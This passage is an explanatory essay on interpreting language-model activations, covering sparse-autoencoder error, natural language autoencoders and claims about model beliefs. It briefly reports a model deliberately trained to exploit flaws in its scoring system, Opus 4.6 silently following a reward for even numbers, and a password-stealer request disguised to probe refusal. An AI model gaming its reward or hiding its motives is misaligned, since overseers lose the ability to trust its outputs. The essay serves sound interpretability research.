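Researchers sometimes call the remainder "dark matter", but the term covers several quantities. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), published figures for it are not interchangeable. The survey also describes an attempt to predict how the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, using a power law plus a constant. A constant above zero would mean that some error remains however large the dictionary becomes. The origin of the constant is unresolved.

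The most familiar measure, the share of variance explained, can be very misleading. Suppose 99% of the variation in a model's activations lies along one direction, and an autoencoder reproduces that direction perfectly but misses 30% of everything else. Its total error is 30% of 1%, so it explains 99.7% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happens in real models. If w is the share of variation along the dominant direction, the error outside that direction is larger than the reported error by a factor of about

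1 / (1 − w)

For the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor was about 890. Autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

The remainder is also larger for some inputs than for others. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with odd capitals and scrambled words, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its answer, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained few texts like this. This gap is a problem because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have good reason to write unusual prompts.

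### Sentences instead of features

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not use a dictionary. The method trains one copy of a language model to turn an activation pattern into a short English description, and a second copy to turn the description back into activations. The closer the result is to the original pattern, the better the score. For three Claude models, the descriptions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

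The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and later model. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the description into activations and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The descriptions have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

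However, many individual statements in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

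*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a more troubling result for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. These systems start by imitating Claude's descriptions. When those descriptions were deliberately false, the trained system still recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% when they were normal, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. A system that started from only the paragraph about the last token recovered 67%.

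Šekrst and Geld point out that the score shows only that a description identifies an activation pattern, not that it describes what the pattern does. A cloakroom ticket likewise identifies a coat without describing it. The problem resembles the triviality result for causal abstraction, where a flexible enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Here, the second copy of the model can learn to recover the activations from an incorrect description.

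Better tests compare the descriptions with something other than the activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age and native language and the period of a book. The model was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, so the descriptions contained information that it couldn't otherwise report. They also found that briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training reduced false ones. Longer training on reconstruction alone made some results worse, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

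### What a model believes

Statements such as "the model knows this is false" go beyond naming a feature. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argued that researchers should explain models in terms of propositional attitudes. These are stances towards what a whole sentence expresses, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting that to be true or giving it a certain probability. People explain one another in terms of such attitudes, and Chalmers expects them to be central to explaining AI systems. He called the main challenge "thought logging", which means building a system that records a model's relevant attitudes over time.

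A feature for "rabbit" does not specify a propositional attitude, such as a belief or a desire, because it is not a proposition. Its activation implies neither "there is a rabbit" nor "the line should end in 'rabbit'". Descriptions in English come closer because they contain whole sentences, but they do not specify which attitude the model has toward what those sentences state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When they changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the description of the model's activations, and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the internal state could equally be a representation of the instructions or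 a tendency towards a certain kind of output, because the same steering would push any of these in the same direction.

A belief that even numbers earn a reward, unlike a mere tendency to produce them, should also affect how the model answers a question about the scoring rule or what it advises someone else to do. The published experiment doesn't test for these effects, which might help tell the two apart.

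Training a system to report a model's beliefs directly is also difficult. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden prompt contained, but have no comparable list of a model's beliefs. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement of that method for general readers, has a section on what Claude "thinks but doesn't say", although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the model's true belief is unobservable.

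Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make the model decline to answer. These features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented name. The features track whether a name is familiar, which usually goes along with whether the model knows the answer. Describing them as tracking knowledge is therefore right most of the time, but it failed when the researchers asked for a paper by an author whose name was familiar. The model didn't know the answer and made up a paper.

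### When a small error doesn't matter

Many researchers would say that semantic explanations are worth using before an exact account exists. If an explanation predicts what a model will do and lets people change that behavior, the details it leaves out may be unimportant. Simon and colleagues compare a scientific theory to a map, which would be useless if it were as large as the world, and argue that a theory should give up detail for insight.

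Two studies provide good evidence for this view. *ReSAE* (2026) compares two ways of training sparse autoencoders on the language model Pythia-1.4B. One explained less of the variance but better preserved the model's predictions when the researchers replaced several layers at once. So the harm to the output doesn't depend only on the size of the error in the activations, which is also why the 1% error in the earlier example could do a lot of harm. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model tended to add an unrequested verse about its own poem. When the researchers suppressed a few features related to those flaws, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%, even though the account of the features was far from complete.

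Smolensky would have agreed that an approximate explanation can be a good one. Under his idea of refinement, a theorist must also say when the approximation holds, and Simon and colleagues ask the same of a theory of deep learning. Explanations of language models rarely include these conditions. Researchers can list the prompts on which an explanation worked, but they generally can't derive from the weights where it will fail.

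Researchers can measure some of the limits of semantic explanations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a system trained to describe one model's activations also works on lightly retrained versions of that model, with little loss in the variance explained. Predicting behaviour under different prompts has gone less well. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that use activations, including natural-language descriptions, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether their own system could identify when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and accuracy didn't improve after the first fifth of training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about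 what the model would have done otherwise.

People usually make semantic claims about a model to predict new cases. Someone who says that a model "knows" a statement is false expects it to avoid relying on that statement elsewhere, and someone who says that it "plans" expects it to prepare for other endings in other poems. To make such a claim usable, a researcher would need to say which prompts and which model it covers, what happened when the relevant activations were changed, and how often the expected result failed to appear. For the rhymes, the researcher would report that features for a planned word appeared in about half the poems, and that when features for a chosen word were added in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.
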